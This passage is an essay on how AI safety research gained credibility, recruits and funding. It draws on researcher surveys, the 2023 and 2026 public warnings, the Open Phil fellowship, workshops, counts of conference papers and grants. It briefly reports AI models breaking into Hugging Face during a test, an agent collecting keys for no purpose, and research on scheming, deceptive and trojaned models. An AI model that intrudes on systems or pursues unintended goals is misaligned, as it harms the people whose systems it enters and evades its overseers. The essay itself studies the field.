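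Researchers can also be concerned about extinction without it being their main concern. Portfolio mentions a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern in response to an open-ended question. In the December 2024 survey, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread warranted substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for a powerful AI with badly set goals.

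The survey evidence for the credibility argument is therefore mixed. Support for safety research rose by about twenty points between 2016 and 2022, while the subject was becoming an ordinary part of the conferences, but the median researcher's estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome did not change. This is what one would expect if papers had made the topic respectable without making catastrophe seem more likely, although growing attention to bias and self-driving cars could also explain the rise in support.

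A survey can also reduce stigma by showing researchers what their colleagues think. AI Impacts published its 2016 results in a peer-reviewed journal, and Katja Grace, who leads the series, writes in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the paper was the 16th "most discussed" in the world in 2017. A researcher who thought nobody else was worried could learn from it that about half of respondents wanted more safety research. A paper about image classifiers would not correct that mistake, so the survey may be the best example of a paper that reduced stigma, even though it contained no machine learning.

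### Baum's proposals for changing norms

Seth Baum, who had interviewed Amodei in 2016, thought more than most about how researchers' attitudes might change. His paper *On the promotion of safe and socially beneficial artificial intelligence* (2017) distinguished two ways to get AI researchers to choose safer designs. Extrinsic measures impose rules or incentives from outside, while intrinsic measures make researchers want to choose such designs. He thought most earlier work had neglected intrinsic measures.

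He argued that the two are connected, because researchers' reactions can determine whether a rule works. Most dog owners obey laws about cleaning up after their dogs, although the police rarely enforce them. But some people believe that an American ban on burning the flag would lead to more burning, because it would turn the act into a protest. Karnofsky similarly worried that regulation might turn researchers against any discussion of risk.

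Baum's intrinsic measures include building social norms within the field, having respected people deliver the message and framing it in an appealing way. The credibility argument relied on much the same measures, with ML researchers with good publication records as the respected messengers and safety framed as an ordinary engineering problem. But Baum was trying to change what researchers build, which may be easier than changing what they believe. A researcher can follow a norm of testing systems carefully without thinking that AI might kill everyone.

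He also suggested stigmatizing AI that is not beneficial, whereas proponents of the credibility argument usually wanted to remove a stigma. His approach might work well against careless engineering. But it would be risky while people disagreed about which systems were dangerous, because researchers might hide their doubts about the safety argument, just as others had hidden their fears.

Baum acknowledged that little research had been done on promoting beneficial AI, so he borrowed examples from subjects such as environmental protection. These examples make his proposals plausible, but they do not show that AI researchers would respond similarly. By his own reasoning, researchers might also resent feeling that outsiders were managing their attitudes.

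### ChatGPT and the public warnings of 2023

Public expression of concern changed most in 2023, seven years after *Concrete Problems*. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. The following March, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May, hundreds of scientists and executives signed a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Someone who thought the danger was imaginary could have honestly signed the more cautious 2015 letter, but not this statement.

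Yoshua Bengio signed all three, so he had known about the subject since at least 2015. He was also among the most respected people in machine learning and had little to fear from colleagues' mockery. In April 2023 he wrote on his blog that he probably would not have signed the pause letter a year earlier, and that an unexpected acceleration in AI had changed his mind. In July he told the US Senate that he and other leading researchers used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, and now thought it might be a few years to a few decades away.

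In a blog post that August, he wrote that accepting the argument was also hard because it meant questioning the value of his life's work. This obstacle differs from both stigma and ordinary disagreement, and a conference paper on reward hacking probably could not have done much about it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* reports that he put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20%, also in 2023.

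Geoffrey Hinton gave a similar account when he left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He told the New York Times that he used to think AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away or more, but no longer did. His wish to speak freely suggests that his job had somewhat discouraged him from speaking, but the change he described was in his view of the technology.

The surveys show the same change in expectations. Portfolio reports that in 2016 respondents gave a 50% chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2061. That date was 2059 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey. The twelve-year drop coincided with the year of ChatGPT, after six years of safety papers in which the date hardly moved. Andrew Ng's comparison with overpopulation on Mars had relied on the danger being far off, so researchers who had agreed with him had less reason to dismiss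 the danger once the date moved closer.

AI Impacts ran its 2022 and 2023 surveys fourteen months apart, one before ChatGPT and the public warnings and one after. The median estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome, however, was 5% both times. If ChatGPT had simply persuaded the field that catastrophe was more likely, the median should have risen. What researchers said publicly changed much more than the typical researcher's private estimate, as the threshold model predicts when people who were already somewhat worried feel free to say so.

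That is good evidence that some concern had been hidden, but it isn't conclusive. The people who signed the statement were a small minority of the field, and some of them, including Bengio and Hinton, said they had changed their minds. A minority can become much more worried without moving the median. The two surveys also drew on different sets of venues. Probably some researchers did become more worried, and a few famous ones made it easier for others to mention concerns they already had.

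### Whether papers prepared the ground

Defenders of the credibility argument can reply that people spoke in 2023 because papers had already made the subject acceptable to discuss. The threshold example, with two researchers at 1 and eight at 5, shows how this could work. Suppose a new chatbot alarms two of the eight so much that they speak without waiting for anyone. Without the paper, the two researchers with thresholds of 1 follow them, which makes four speakers, and the other six stay silent because they need five. If the paper came first, those six need only four, so all ten speak.

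In this example, two people speak with the paper alone, four with the alarmed pair alone, and ten with both. An observer would date the change to the day the pair spoke and might give the paper no credit. But if the eight researchers had started with thresholds of 4, the pair could have led everyone to speak without the paper. The example shows that the reply is coherent, but showing that it is true would take evidence about real researchers.

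Some of that evidence supports the reply. About three months before ChatGPT appeared, AI Impacts' 2022 survey found 69% support for more safety research, so the researchers who suddenly heard Bengio talk about extinction mostly approved of the field already. Dan Hendrycks, who led the Center for AI Safety when it organized the May 2023 statement, had spent years publishing at ML conferences. Two years after the paper that left extinction largely implicit, he asked prominent academics to sign a sentence about it, and many did. His reputation may have helped get his emails answered, though Bengio's and Hinton's signatures must have helped too.

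In their accounts, Bengio and Hinton both pointed to what AI systems could now do, which is evidence against giving papers the main credit. This evidence is limited, because people remember a shock better than the gradual influence of colleagues and students. Both men were also Turing Award winners who needed little protection from stigma. A doctoral student who admitted to worrying about extinction in 2023 might have relied on safety papers for that protection, but such students have left no comparable public record.

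Events after 2023 are another difficulty for the reply. Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek report of a Bloomberg article, says that for most of the two years before the summer of 2026, the people who predicted disaster seemed to be losing the argument as attention moved to the economics of AI. During the same two years, ICML gave prizes to alignment papers and accepted a paper on existential risk. The article attributes the revival of concern to OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 that its models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and to the warnings from insiders that followed. Attention is not the same as stigma, and researchers may have remained free to speak while fewer journalists were listening, but this timing fits poorly with the idea that conference papers drive the debate.

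The most defensible version of the argument is that papers helped make safety research respectable before 2022. After that, faster progress in AI and a few eminent researchers who changed their minds about the risk seem to have done more than papers to make talk of extinction respectable.

### Speaking openly in 2026

In July 2026, more than 1,250 people signed an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Information Age's *‘Superhuman’ AI agents are actively stealing your data* reports that they included researchers and executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta AI, Google DeepMind and Thinking Machines. The article describes the letter as begging the US government to slow AI down, but in the passages it quotes, the signatories say more mildly that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time", and that the world lacks the tools to slow the most advanced AI work deliberately.

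Someone can want such an option without expecting a catastrophe, so the letter, like the 2015 one, is stronger evidence that its signatories supported precaution than that they expected extinction. But employees of the companies building the most advanced systems were now willing to sign a public warning about the pace of their own industry. Shengjia Zhao, Meta AI's chief scientist, added that AI was progressing "at a rate that our society might not be ready for".

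In September several insiders went much further. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly agreed that AI could kill all humans. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). He also considered the risk from present models low, Common Dreams reported in *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*.

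In 2016, *Concrete Problems* stated that nobody needed to invoke extreme scenarios to discuss accidents. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a co-author of the paper, now saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon.

Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, published on-camera interviews with twelve current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reports that Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at two of these companies, compared the chance of extinction to a coin toss, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put it at 10% or more. Palisade admits that the sample is unrepresentative, since it found people through its own contacts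 and those with something to say were more likely to agree to an interview.

Some people in the field may still hide their fears about AI. In a post that Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced, Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to "sound sensible" in the press but express fear in private. This behavior is almost exactly what Kuran described, but the evidence is one man's account of conversations that nobody else can check, written on the day he resigned in protest.

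Other researchers openly reject the worry. The newspaper Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that AI would cause extinction or a comparable loss of control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that some thought the risk low and the evidence very weak, while others thought too little was known to give a number. Three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg put the risk at 60–80%.

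Even some people who firmly reject the belief that AI could cause human extinction now treat it as one a serious person might hold. *How Anti-AI Propaganda Hurts the Public*, a letter to readers from DeepLearning.AI, the education company Andrew Ng founded, deeply disagrees with people who sincerely fear extinction but respects their honesty. It condemns organizations that survey the public to find out which messages will turn people against AI.

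## Recruiting researchers

Researchers who feel free to talk about catastrophe still need jobs where they can work on preventing it. Proponents of the credibility argument expected safety papers to help create those jobs, mainly by making AI safety a subject students could get a PhD in.

### Professors, students and workshops

A student who wanted to write a thesis on reward hacking in 2016 needed a professor to supervise it. The professor had to win grants to pay the student and publish papers to win the grants, so a topic that conference reviewers might not recognize was risky for both. Most reviewers have published at these conferences themselves, so few would know the topic until someone had a paper on it accepted.

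In *Potential Risks from Advanced AI* (2017), Dewey called this a funding puzzle with many "chickens and eggs". A field needs professors who can take students, students who want to work on its problems, and workshops where they can agree on which questions matter most. He wanted to support workshops at ML conferences in particular, but professors and students organize them, so somebody had to interest those people in the problems first.

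An accepted AI safety paper can help recruit researchers in several ways. It shows the next student that a thesis on the subject can lead to publications, and it gives a professor something to cite in a grant application. Its authors can review later papers and eventually supervise students of their own. All of these people can contribute to the field without believing that AI could cause a catastrophe.

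Dewey argued for building a field by comparing two possible futures. In the first, transformative AI arrives somewhat by surprise, when few people have spent their careers on its long-term consequences. He expected such AI to change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In the second, a profession already exists that includes some of the best people in machine learning and policy, and its members have long been criticizing one another's work. He thought a good outcome was a lot more likely in the second future. But he also imagined that AI might arrive early in the first, so the second has more time as well as more experts, and some of its advantage may come from the extra time.

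He thought academic field-building was among the best ways to prepare for transformative AI, even if it came within twenty years, because PhD students in machine learning already had many of the necessary skills. He was much less sure how to build a field of AI strategy, which would study what governments and companies should do, because no existing academic discipline contained the right people.

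Field-building also gave him something to measure, since a funder can track a field's size and quality but can't rerun history to learn which intervention made civilization safer. He admitted that growth might be the wrong goal.

### The Open Philanthropy AI Fellowship

In the same talk, Dewey said that Open Philanthropy had so far supported students mainly through grants to their professors, and that it hoped to start paying some students directly. He expected much of the good research to come from people who had started thinking about the problems early in their careers.

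In May 2018, Open Philanthropy awarded its first AI fellowships to seven PhD students, chosen from more than 180 applicants, at a cost of about $1.2 million over five years (*Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2018 Class*, 2018). It looked for strong academic records, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and a plan to center their research on AI's large-scale, long-term effects. By 2021 the fellowship offered $40,000 a year plus tuition and fees for up to five years. Bergal (2021), in *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, advertised it to a mailing list for women in machine learning and invited even students who already had funding to apply.

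The programme stayed small. Open Philanthropy's *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2019 Class* (2019) lists eight fellows, and Good Ventures' *Open Phil AI Fellowship — 2020 Class* (2020) lists ten, from more than 380 applicants. For 2021, Good Ventures lists five fellows and Open Philanthropy four, and the 2022 class had eleven. Over five years, the programme had about 40 fellows and cost roughly $9 million. Applications more than doubled between 2019 and 2020, which may reflect growing interest in the long-term effects of AI, though a generous stipend appeals to students regardless of their views on the subject.

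Fellows were largely free to decide what research would be most valuable. In the 2018 class, Aditi Raghunathan wanted to make ML systems provably reliable even under attack, Felix Berkenkamp worked on robots that learn safely, and Ruth Fong studied what happens inside neural networks. All three subjects are close to the problems that Amodei and colleagues listed in 2016 or to later safety research. Noam Brown, by contrast, had built the first program to beat top professionals at no-limit poker, and Jon Gauthier modelled how people learn language. An Open Philanthropy employee later wrote that the fellows were mostly not early-career "AI safety" researchers. The Future of Life Institute offers PhD students a similar stipend but restricts it to research on "AI Existential Safety".

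The award announcements describe fellows' interests at the start and do not follow their careers, but a few outcomes are public. Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) lists Adam Gleave, from the 2022 class, as a contributor from FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research. FAR.AI dates from 2022, the year of his award, so the fellowship probably did not draw him into the subject. Collin Burns, from the 2021 class, went to OpenAI and led a study of how weaker supervisors might train stronger models. Brown also went to OpenAI, where he helped develop models that reason at length before answering, which made AI systems more capable. These three are easy to trace because they are well known, so their careers are a poor guide to those of the other fellows.

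### What a workshop is worth

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks led, tried to estimate how much research its recruitment programmes produced per dollar. Three of the programmes were connected with NeurIPS: a workshop, a social event, and a competition to detect "trojans", which are hidden behaviours planted in a model.

The modellers measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is roughly a year's work on adversarial robustness (making systems hard to fool with doctored inputs) by a research scientist of average ability. They counted a professor's year as ten of these, and an engineer's or PhD student's as a tenth of one. They also weighted topics, so that a year on trojans was worth ten on adversarial robustness. They discounted research by 20% for each year of delay, reasoning that people who join a young field early have more influence on it.

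The modellers' simplest example shows the method. Suppose a programme costs $100,000 and reaches 100 researchers who would otherwise do nothing relevant to safety. Afterwards each of them does research with an average relevance of 0.01 for 60 years. Leaving out discounting, the benefit is

100 × 60 × 0.01 = 60 research years,

or 600 per $1 million. The full models gave these results:

| Programme | Cost | Extra research years | Research years per $1 million |
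|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 |
| Trojan competition | $65,000 | 26 | 390 |
| Paying a talented scientist for one year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Paying a talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

The last two rows are hypothetical programmes that the modellers added for comparison. Most of the difference comes from cost, since the social cost about $15 per person and the scientist cost $500,000.

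The weakest assumption is how much attending changes people's research. The modellers asked staff with experience of the programmes to guess which topics participants worked on before and after, instead of surveying the participants. For the competition, they assumed that 2% of the research by scientists, professors and PhD students who took part would move to trojans. For the social, they counted anyone who stayed more than five minutes as an attendee. A reader who examined the code calculated that each attendee would produce about half an extra year of research on average, and found this surprising. The model's heavy weighting of professors raises that average, but it is still high for a social event.

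The benefit is roughly proportional to the assumed change in research, so the workshop would still rank above the scientist if the modellers had overestimated its effect tenfold, but not twentyfold. They acknowledged that plausible disagreements about which research is relevant could change the results by a factor of more than a thousand. They intended the models to support decisions without settling them, and recommended that future evaluations compare participants' research records with those of a control group.

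The table also undervalues fellowships, because the modellers assumed that a funded PhD student's contribution would end with the funding, while a workshop could influence its participants for decades. But the case for funding PhD students is largely that they will go on to work in the field.

The workshop also offered prizes to authors whose papers included an appendix analyzing existential risk. This was a direct way to get ML researchers to consider the argument about extinction. An author could write such an appendix just for the money, and the modellers expected only a small effect on later research.

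### How many researchers and papers there are

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety in 2025, and another 500 on policy, advocacy and other non-technical work. Its author had estimated about 300 and 100 for 2022. For each organization, he looked at staff pages, LinkedIn profiles and published research, then made what he called an intuitive guess.

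Readers challenged several of the guesses. One thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, rather than the 30 listed. Another, who remembered the field in 2015, thought at most 30 people were then working on existential risk from AI, rather than the analysis's estimate of about 50. The author agreed that 50 was too high, because he had assumed each organization had as many staff when it opened as it did in 2025. The field has therefore probably grown faster since 2015 than his graph shows. University research groups account for only about a fifth of the technical staff on his list, so most full-time safety researchers now work outside the academic departments that the PhD route was meant to fill.

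Counts of papers show much faster growth. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 analysis, used a language model to classify the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers that ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS had accepted since 2019. It found nine safety papers in 2019, or 0.3% of that year's papers. The share was 1.0% in 2022, 1.5% in 2023 and 4.2% in 2024. At ICLR and ICML in 2026, 999 papers were about safety, or 8.3%.

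The share of papers on safety barely changed between 2016 and the release of ChatGPT, then rose quickly. If conference papers mainly attracted people by example, a steadier rise might have been expected. PhD students who started around 2018 were finishing their degrees by then and may explain part of the increase, but the analysis found that growth in 2026 came mostly from papers with no verified link to the safety organizations, programmes or funders it tracked. It verified such a link for 150 of the 954 papers it could check from 2026, compared with five of the nine from 2019. The method misses some links, and nine papers are too few for a reliable percentage. Even so, hundreds of researchers with no visible connection to the people who worried about catastrophe in 2015 were now publishing on safety.

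A broader definition produces far larger totals. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) at Georgetown University tracks AI research in English across a much larger set of publications. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* estimates that about 45,000 safety-related articles came out between 2018 and 2023, about 2% of all AI research. The newer tables in ETO's *AI safety* list 11,829 articles with American authors from 2019–2024, or 21% of the total. That implies about 56,000 articles overall, nearly a hundred times the 585 in the conference count for the same years.

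Part of this gap exists because ETO covers far more than three conferences, and the rest because it defines AI safety more broadly. ETO's *How we define AI safety* includes any research focused on making AI systems do their intended job with minimal harmful side effects in real-world use. That covers work on biased training data and on explaining a system's decisions, whereas fairness and explainability are separate categories in the conference count. ETO ordinarily leaves out research agendas, so "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would probably not count. ETO calls its totals estimates and warns readers with longer-term concerns that the numbers may cover different research from what they have in mind.

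The choice of definition affects the field's measured growth as well as its size. ETO's total rose about fourfold from 2018 to 2023, while the conference count rose elevenfold from 2019 to 2023, starting from only nine papers. Neither figure separates people who hope to prevent a catastrophe from people who want to make chatbots less offensive to customers, though a proponent could cite either as evidence of success.

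### Other ways into the field

People can also enter AI safety through a company, a short training programme or online writing. Companies can offer high salaries and access to the newest models. Google DeepMind has researchers on 107 of the safety papers in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the most of any company, followed by OpenAI with 74 and Anthropic with 51. Yet Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies. It also says that it mostly covers problems on which people can already write papers, so it may miss some early work by companies and independent researchers.

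MATS, the best-known training programme, pairs newcomers with experienced safety researchers for a few months. The conference count lists it as the lead organization on 48 papers, more than any company or university institute. But the counting rules favour it, because a fellowship programme gets credit if the authors merely thank it in the acknowledgements, while a company gets credit only if its researchers led the paper.

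These papers also show that MATS is partly a route into ML conferences. Someone can spend a few months with a mentor, publish the results at ICML and use the paper to apply for a job or a PhD. Training programmes need experienced mentors, who are scarce. A participant in an online discussion about recruiting AI researchers recalled that one bootcamp had accepted about 30 of 500 applicants, and a research camp 40 of 200. If those figures are right, more mentors, whom universities and companies train, would have helped these programmes more than extra publicity.

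Online writing attracts different people than conferences do. Someone who decides to enter the field after reading Bostrom or a safety forum is usually already worried about catastrophe but may know little machine learning. A student who comes across safety at NeurIPS has the technical skills but may have no interest in catastrophe. A critic of a plan to convert AI researchers through personal conversations preferred to look for talented students who already shared the concern. He pointed out that more than 10,000 people had attended NeurIPS in 2019, so talking to each of them would take an enormous amount of time. Several prominent researchers had also spent dozens of hours on the arguments without being convinced. Papers save time because thousands of people can read them, but they do little to persuade researchers who already know the arguments and remain unconvinced.

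Safety organizations can also reach researchers at a conference without submitting papers for review. FAR.AI reports in *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025) that more than 300 researchers came to an alignment workshop held just before NeurIPS in December 2025. Researchers already travelling to NeurIPS could easily attend. The talks covered deception and sabotage by advanced models.

### Catastrophe or ordinary reliability

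Most of the safety papers at the big conferences are on subjects that would matter even if AI posed no threat to human survival. Across all years, *How much of ML research is about AI safety* counts 657 papers on interpretability, the study of how models work internally, and 457 on training models to behave as intended. Another 783 deal with adversarial robustness, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, or safeguards against misuse. These subjects make up about four-fifths of the safety papers.

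Only 34 papers are about models that scheme or deceive. Nine are about control, which aims to keep people safe from a model even if it is trying to cause harm, and five are about models that researchers train to misbehave in order to study them. These three subjects are the closest to the scenario Ngo and colleagues described, and they make up about 2% of the safety papers.

This understates how much work people do on them, since many such studies come out as preprints or company reports. A paper on interpretability may also later help someone catch a deceptive model. The analysis did not score papers for relevance to existential risk, because language models judged this badly and people could disagree about it too. It is therefore safer to conclude that publishable problems have drawn many people to safety research in a broad sense than that they have drawn few to work on catastrophic risks.

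Proponents answer that a larger pool of researchers is useful either way. Hendrycks argued this in 2021, and Dewey thought a new field would be a good result even if alignment proved easier than expected. Some also hope that someone who has spent years on robustness could switch to a more urgent problem if one appeared. How well this works depends on how far general ML skills carry over to alignment. In another online discussion, someone who tried to model the contribution of academics assumed that these skills carry over fairly well. His critic agreed that some mainstream research helps, but expected academics to contribute much less to the central problems.

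The three conferences accepted 101 safety papers in 2023 and 744 in 2025. This supports the optimistic view of skills, since such growth would hardly have been possible unless many ML researchers could take up the subject quickly. But if researchers can switch within a year or two once AI systems make the problems pressing, a funder gains less by persuading them ten years in advance. Early recruits still helped those who came later. The 2017 experiments with human preferences, for example, gave later researchers a training method to study and improve once chatbots used it.

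### What a fair comparison would need

Measuring what a recruitment effort achieved requires estimating what the recruits would have done without it. The AI Fellowship is a promising case because Open Philanthropy had more than 180 applicants for seven places in 2018 and must have turned down students nearly as good as the ones it chose. A researcher could follow both groups for ten years and have judges rate how relevant each student's work was to catastrophic risk, without telling them who had won. Many of the runners-up probably did a PhD anyway, since students with other funding could apply, so the comparison would show what the fellowship added to a PhD.

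The groups are small, however. If 24 of 40 fellows and 16 of 40 runners-up ended up working on catastrophic risk, the difference of 20 percentage points would still fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The randomness of peer review would make it easier to measure how acceptance at a conference affects researchers' careers. If luck largely decides which borderline papers get in, authors whose first safety paper was narrowly accepted should otherwise resemble those whose paper was narrowly rejected. Later differences in their careers would probably be due to the acceptance. The comparison would have to track what happened to rejected papers, since authors often submit them elsewhere, as Ngo and colleagues did.

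Measuring the effect on authors would not be enough, because the credibility argument is mainly about the people who notice their success. To measure the effect on those people, someone could compare departments where a professor's safety paper was narrowly accepted with departments where one was narrowly rejected, and count how many new students chose AI safety. The study would also have to estimate how many of those students would otherwise have come through MATS, a company or a forum, and record whether they took supervisors' time away from other safety students.

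The work recruits leave behind probably matters less than the safety work they take up. Suppose each doubling of effort in a field produces about the same amount of progress, and 100 people move from a field of 30,000 that makes AI more capable to a safety field of 300. The safety field grows by a third, while the capabilities field shrinks by only 0.3%. Nearly all the benefit then comes from the recruits' safety work, so a headcount that ignores what they work on leaves out most of what a funder needs to know.

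## Attracting research funding

In 2015, the field had little money for students, workshops and research centres. In a survey published that August, Karnofsky's organization put the annual budgets of MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, trace the field back to a small group of private donors and name the technology investor Peter Thiel as MIRI's lead donor. Proponents of the credibility argument expected that once safety was an ordinary research topic, public agencies and mainstream foundations would fund it too.

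They had some reason to expect this, because public agencies leave much of the judgement to researchers. Under the US National Science Foundation's call for proposals *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023), a programme officer and usually three to ten outside experts assess each application. Experts who have seen capable colleagues publish on reward hacking are less likely to reject a proposal about it. In 2016 Karnofsky knew of government funders interested in AI risk, but they seemed to him to operate under "heavy constraints".

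### The 2015 grants programme

The first large sum came from Elon Musk, who was already worried about AI. After the Puerto Rico conference, he promised the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research, and the institute invited proposals for about $6 million of it. On 1 July, Tegmark (2015) announced in *And the winners are…* that 37 of the almost 300 teams that applied would share about $7 million over three years. Open Philanthropy had added $1,186,000 because it thought the panel would otherwise have to reject good projects.

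The researchers on the expert panel decided who got the money, but two donors who were already concerned had decided to provide it. Open Philanthropy would not have joined without the panel. The winners included Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, who worked on keeping superintelligent systems aligned with human values, and Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon University, who wanted AI systems to explain their decisions. Other winners studied the economic effects of AI and human control over weapons.

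Open Philanthropy described the programme as the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. It wanted applicants to feel their time was well spent, and it worried that rejecting talented academics could put them off the subject. But the institute told finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and some strong proposals from leading institutions dropped out between rounds. Open Philanthropy suspected that the small budgets had contributed, and that this was one reason the winners included relatively little deep learning. If so, the programme had particular trouble attracting the researchers whose reputations would have helped it most.

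Open Philanthropy's *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) assessed the grants' results after a year and a half. By the institute's count, the grants had led to 43 peer-reviewed papers, and grantees had organized or joined 87 workshops. The grants also supported the workshop Jacob Steinhardt helped run at ICML in 2016. Open Philanthropy believed the programme had increased the "perceived legitimacy and necessity" of safety research, though it didn't know by how much. It thought its contribution had added relatively little to this effect, since the programme would have gone ahead without it.

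Funding came first and paid for the papers that were supposed to attract funding. This is not in itself an objection, since someone has to fund a field's first papers. But only later funding from people who were not already worried about AI safety can count as a benefit of the credibility gained by publishing.

The same review reports an early sign of such money. An NSF programme director contacted Stuart Russell partly because of the 2015 open letter, and Russell argued for including some wording like the institute's in an NSF call for proposals. Open Philanthropy concluded that academics like Russell might have more influence on public agencies than it had thought. It also wondered whether publicity about the grants had helped prompt a programme on explainable AI at DARPA, the US military's research agency, but had no specific evidence of this. The NSF episode suggests that reputation can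 help influence a public agency, but Russell's came from a long career and a standard textbook, and the letter that helped prompt the contact was not peer-reviewed.

Open Philanthropy had also become more concerned that some researchers would relabel their existing work as safety research without changing it. They have more reason to do this as safety research becomes more respectable and better funded.

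### Berkeley and Montreal

By May 2016 Musk had turned his attention and a good deal of his money to OpenAI. Karnofsky knew of no other private donor giving on a similar scale to reduce the risks of advanced AI. That August, Open Philanthropy gave the University of California, Berkeley $5,555,550 over five years to start the Center for Human-Compatible AI, led by Russell.

Open Philanthropy made the grant partly to make it easier for researchers to learn about safety and perhaps build careers in it, and to give those already working on safety more time for it. It also hoped that a well-funded centre at a major university would "solidify the place of this work" within machine learning and AI. This is the credibility argument applied to a research centre instead of a conference paper. Open Philanthropy's early work on field-building had also given it the impression that successful philanthropists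 very often funded new academic centres.

Russell already had some mainstream research funding before machine learning conferences had published much on safety. He had about $280,000 from DARPA and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust, a British charity that supports research in many subjects. He had also applied to NSF for roughly $7–10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy didn't wait for the answer, because such grants were very competitive and the decision was many months away. It knew of no other funder likely to provide substantial money soon.

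When it made the grant, Open Philanthropy forecast a 50% chance that in two years the centre would be spending at least $2 million a year and that at least one of the funder's relevant technical advisers would think the centre had a reasonably good reputation in the field. The spending target was demanding because the grant averaged only about $1.1 million a year. To meet it, the centre would have to raise more elsewhere or spend the grant early.

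When Open Philanthropy announced a renewal in 2021, it did not say whether the forecast had come true, but there is some indirect evidence. Founders Pledge's *Center for Human-Compatible AI*, a recommendation for donors, reports that the centre was funding and training 25–30 PhD students in the 2020–21 academic year. Open Philanthropy said in its 2017 review that one graduate student costs more than $60,000 a year. At that price, 25 students would cost over $1.5 million before the centre paid any staff, so its annual costs were probably close to $2 million by then, although the forecast was for 2018.

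The reputation condition was easier to meet because it required only one favourable adviser. Founders Pledge wrote that the centre's faculty had a very strong reputation and that NeurIPS had accepted three papers by the centre's researchers. It also thought the centre's ability to give the subject academic legitimacy was "likely to be especially valuable". But Founders Pledge was not an independent judge, because it relied on Open Philanthropy's research and had received grants from it.

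The renewal came to $11,955,246 over five years, more than twice the original grant. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists the centre's donations up to June 2022: more than $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy, almost $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and a little more than $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. About 95% came from Open Philanthropy, and the other two donors belonged to the same circle of people worried about catastrophe. The list may leave out government grants to individual professors. Still, six years of research at a leading university had not attracted any comparable donor from outside that circle.

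Open Philanthropy also paid for work at laboratories that were already well regarded. In July 2017, Open Philanthropy (2017) announced $2.4 million over four years for the Montreal Institute for Learning Algorithms, with $1.6 million going to Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues at the Université de Montréal and $800,000 to Joelle Pineau and Doina Precup at McGill University. Open Philanthropy called Bengio's group one of the world's preeminent deep learning labs, and later gave the institute another $2 million over two years. Bengio became one of the best-known people to warn about extinction. He attributed this to the unexpected speed of progress in AI, so the grant may not explain it.

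### The National Science Foundation's programme

On 27 February 2023, NSF published a call for proposals titled "Safe Learning-Enabled Systems", with $20 million to spend over two years. It covered research on machine learning systems that stay safe in unfamiliar conditions, and on ways to detect when they behave abnormally. Universities and non-profits could request up to $1.5 million per project.

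Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million for the programme, a quarter of the planned total. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, the programme's announcement on a forum for alignment researchers, mentions a year of negotiation and calls Open Philanthropy's support "essential". If NSF would not have acted without that support, starting the programme took a donor who already believed in safety research, although public money covered most of the cost.

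The timing fits the credibility argument better. The talks took a year, so they began in early 2022, months before ChatGPT was released, and public alarm about chatbots cannot explain why they started. NSF would probably not have contributed three dollars for every dollar from Open Philanthropy if computer scientists had still considered the subject a joke. Papers may at least have made AI safety respectable enough for a public agency to share the cost with a private donor.

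NSF justified the programme on the grounds that AI systems were getting larger, gaining new capabilities and entering high-stakes uses such as healthcare and criminal justice. The call cites neither an incident nor the success of earlier safety papers, although it uses ideas from them. It lists "competently achieving unintended objectives" among the failures that developers must prevent, which fairly describes the agent that kept collecting keys it had no use for. Published research thus seems to have influenced what NSF funded more than the reason NSF gave for funding it.

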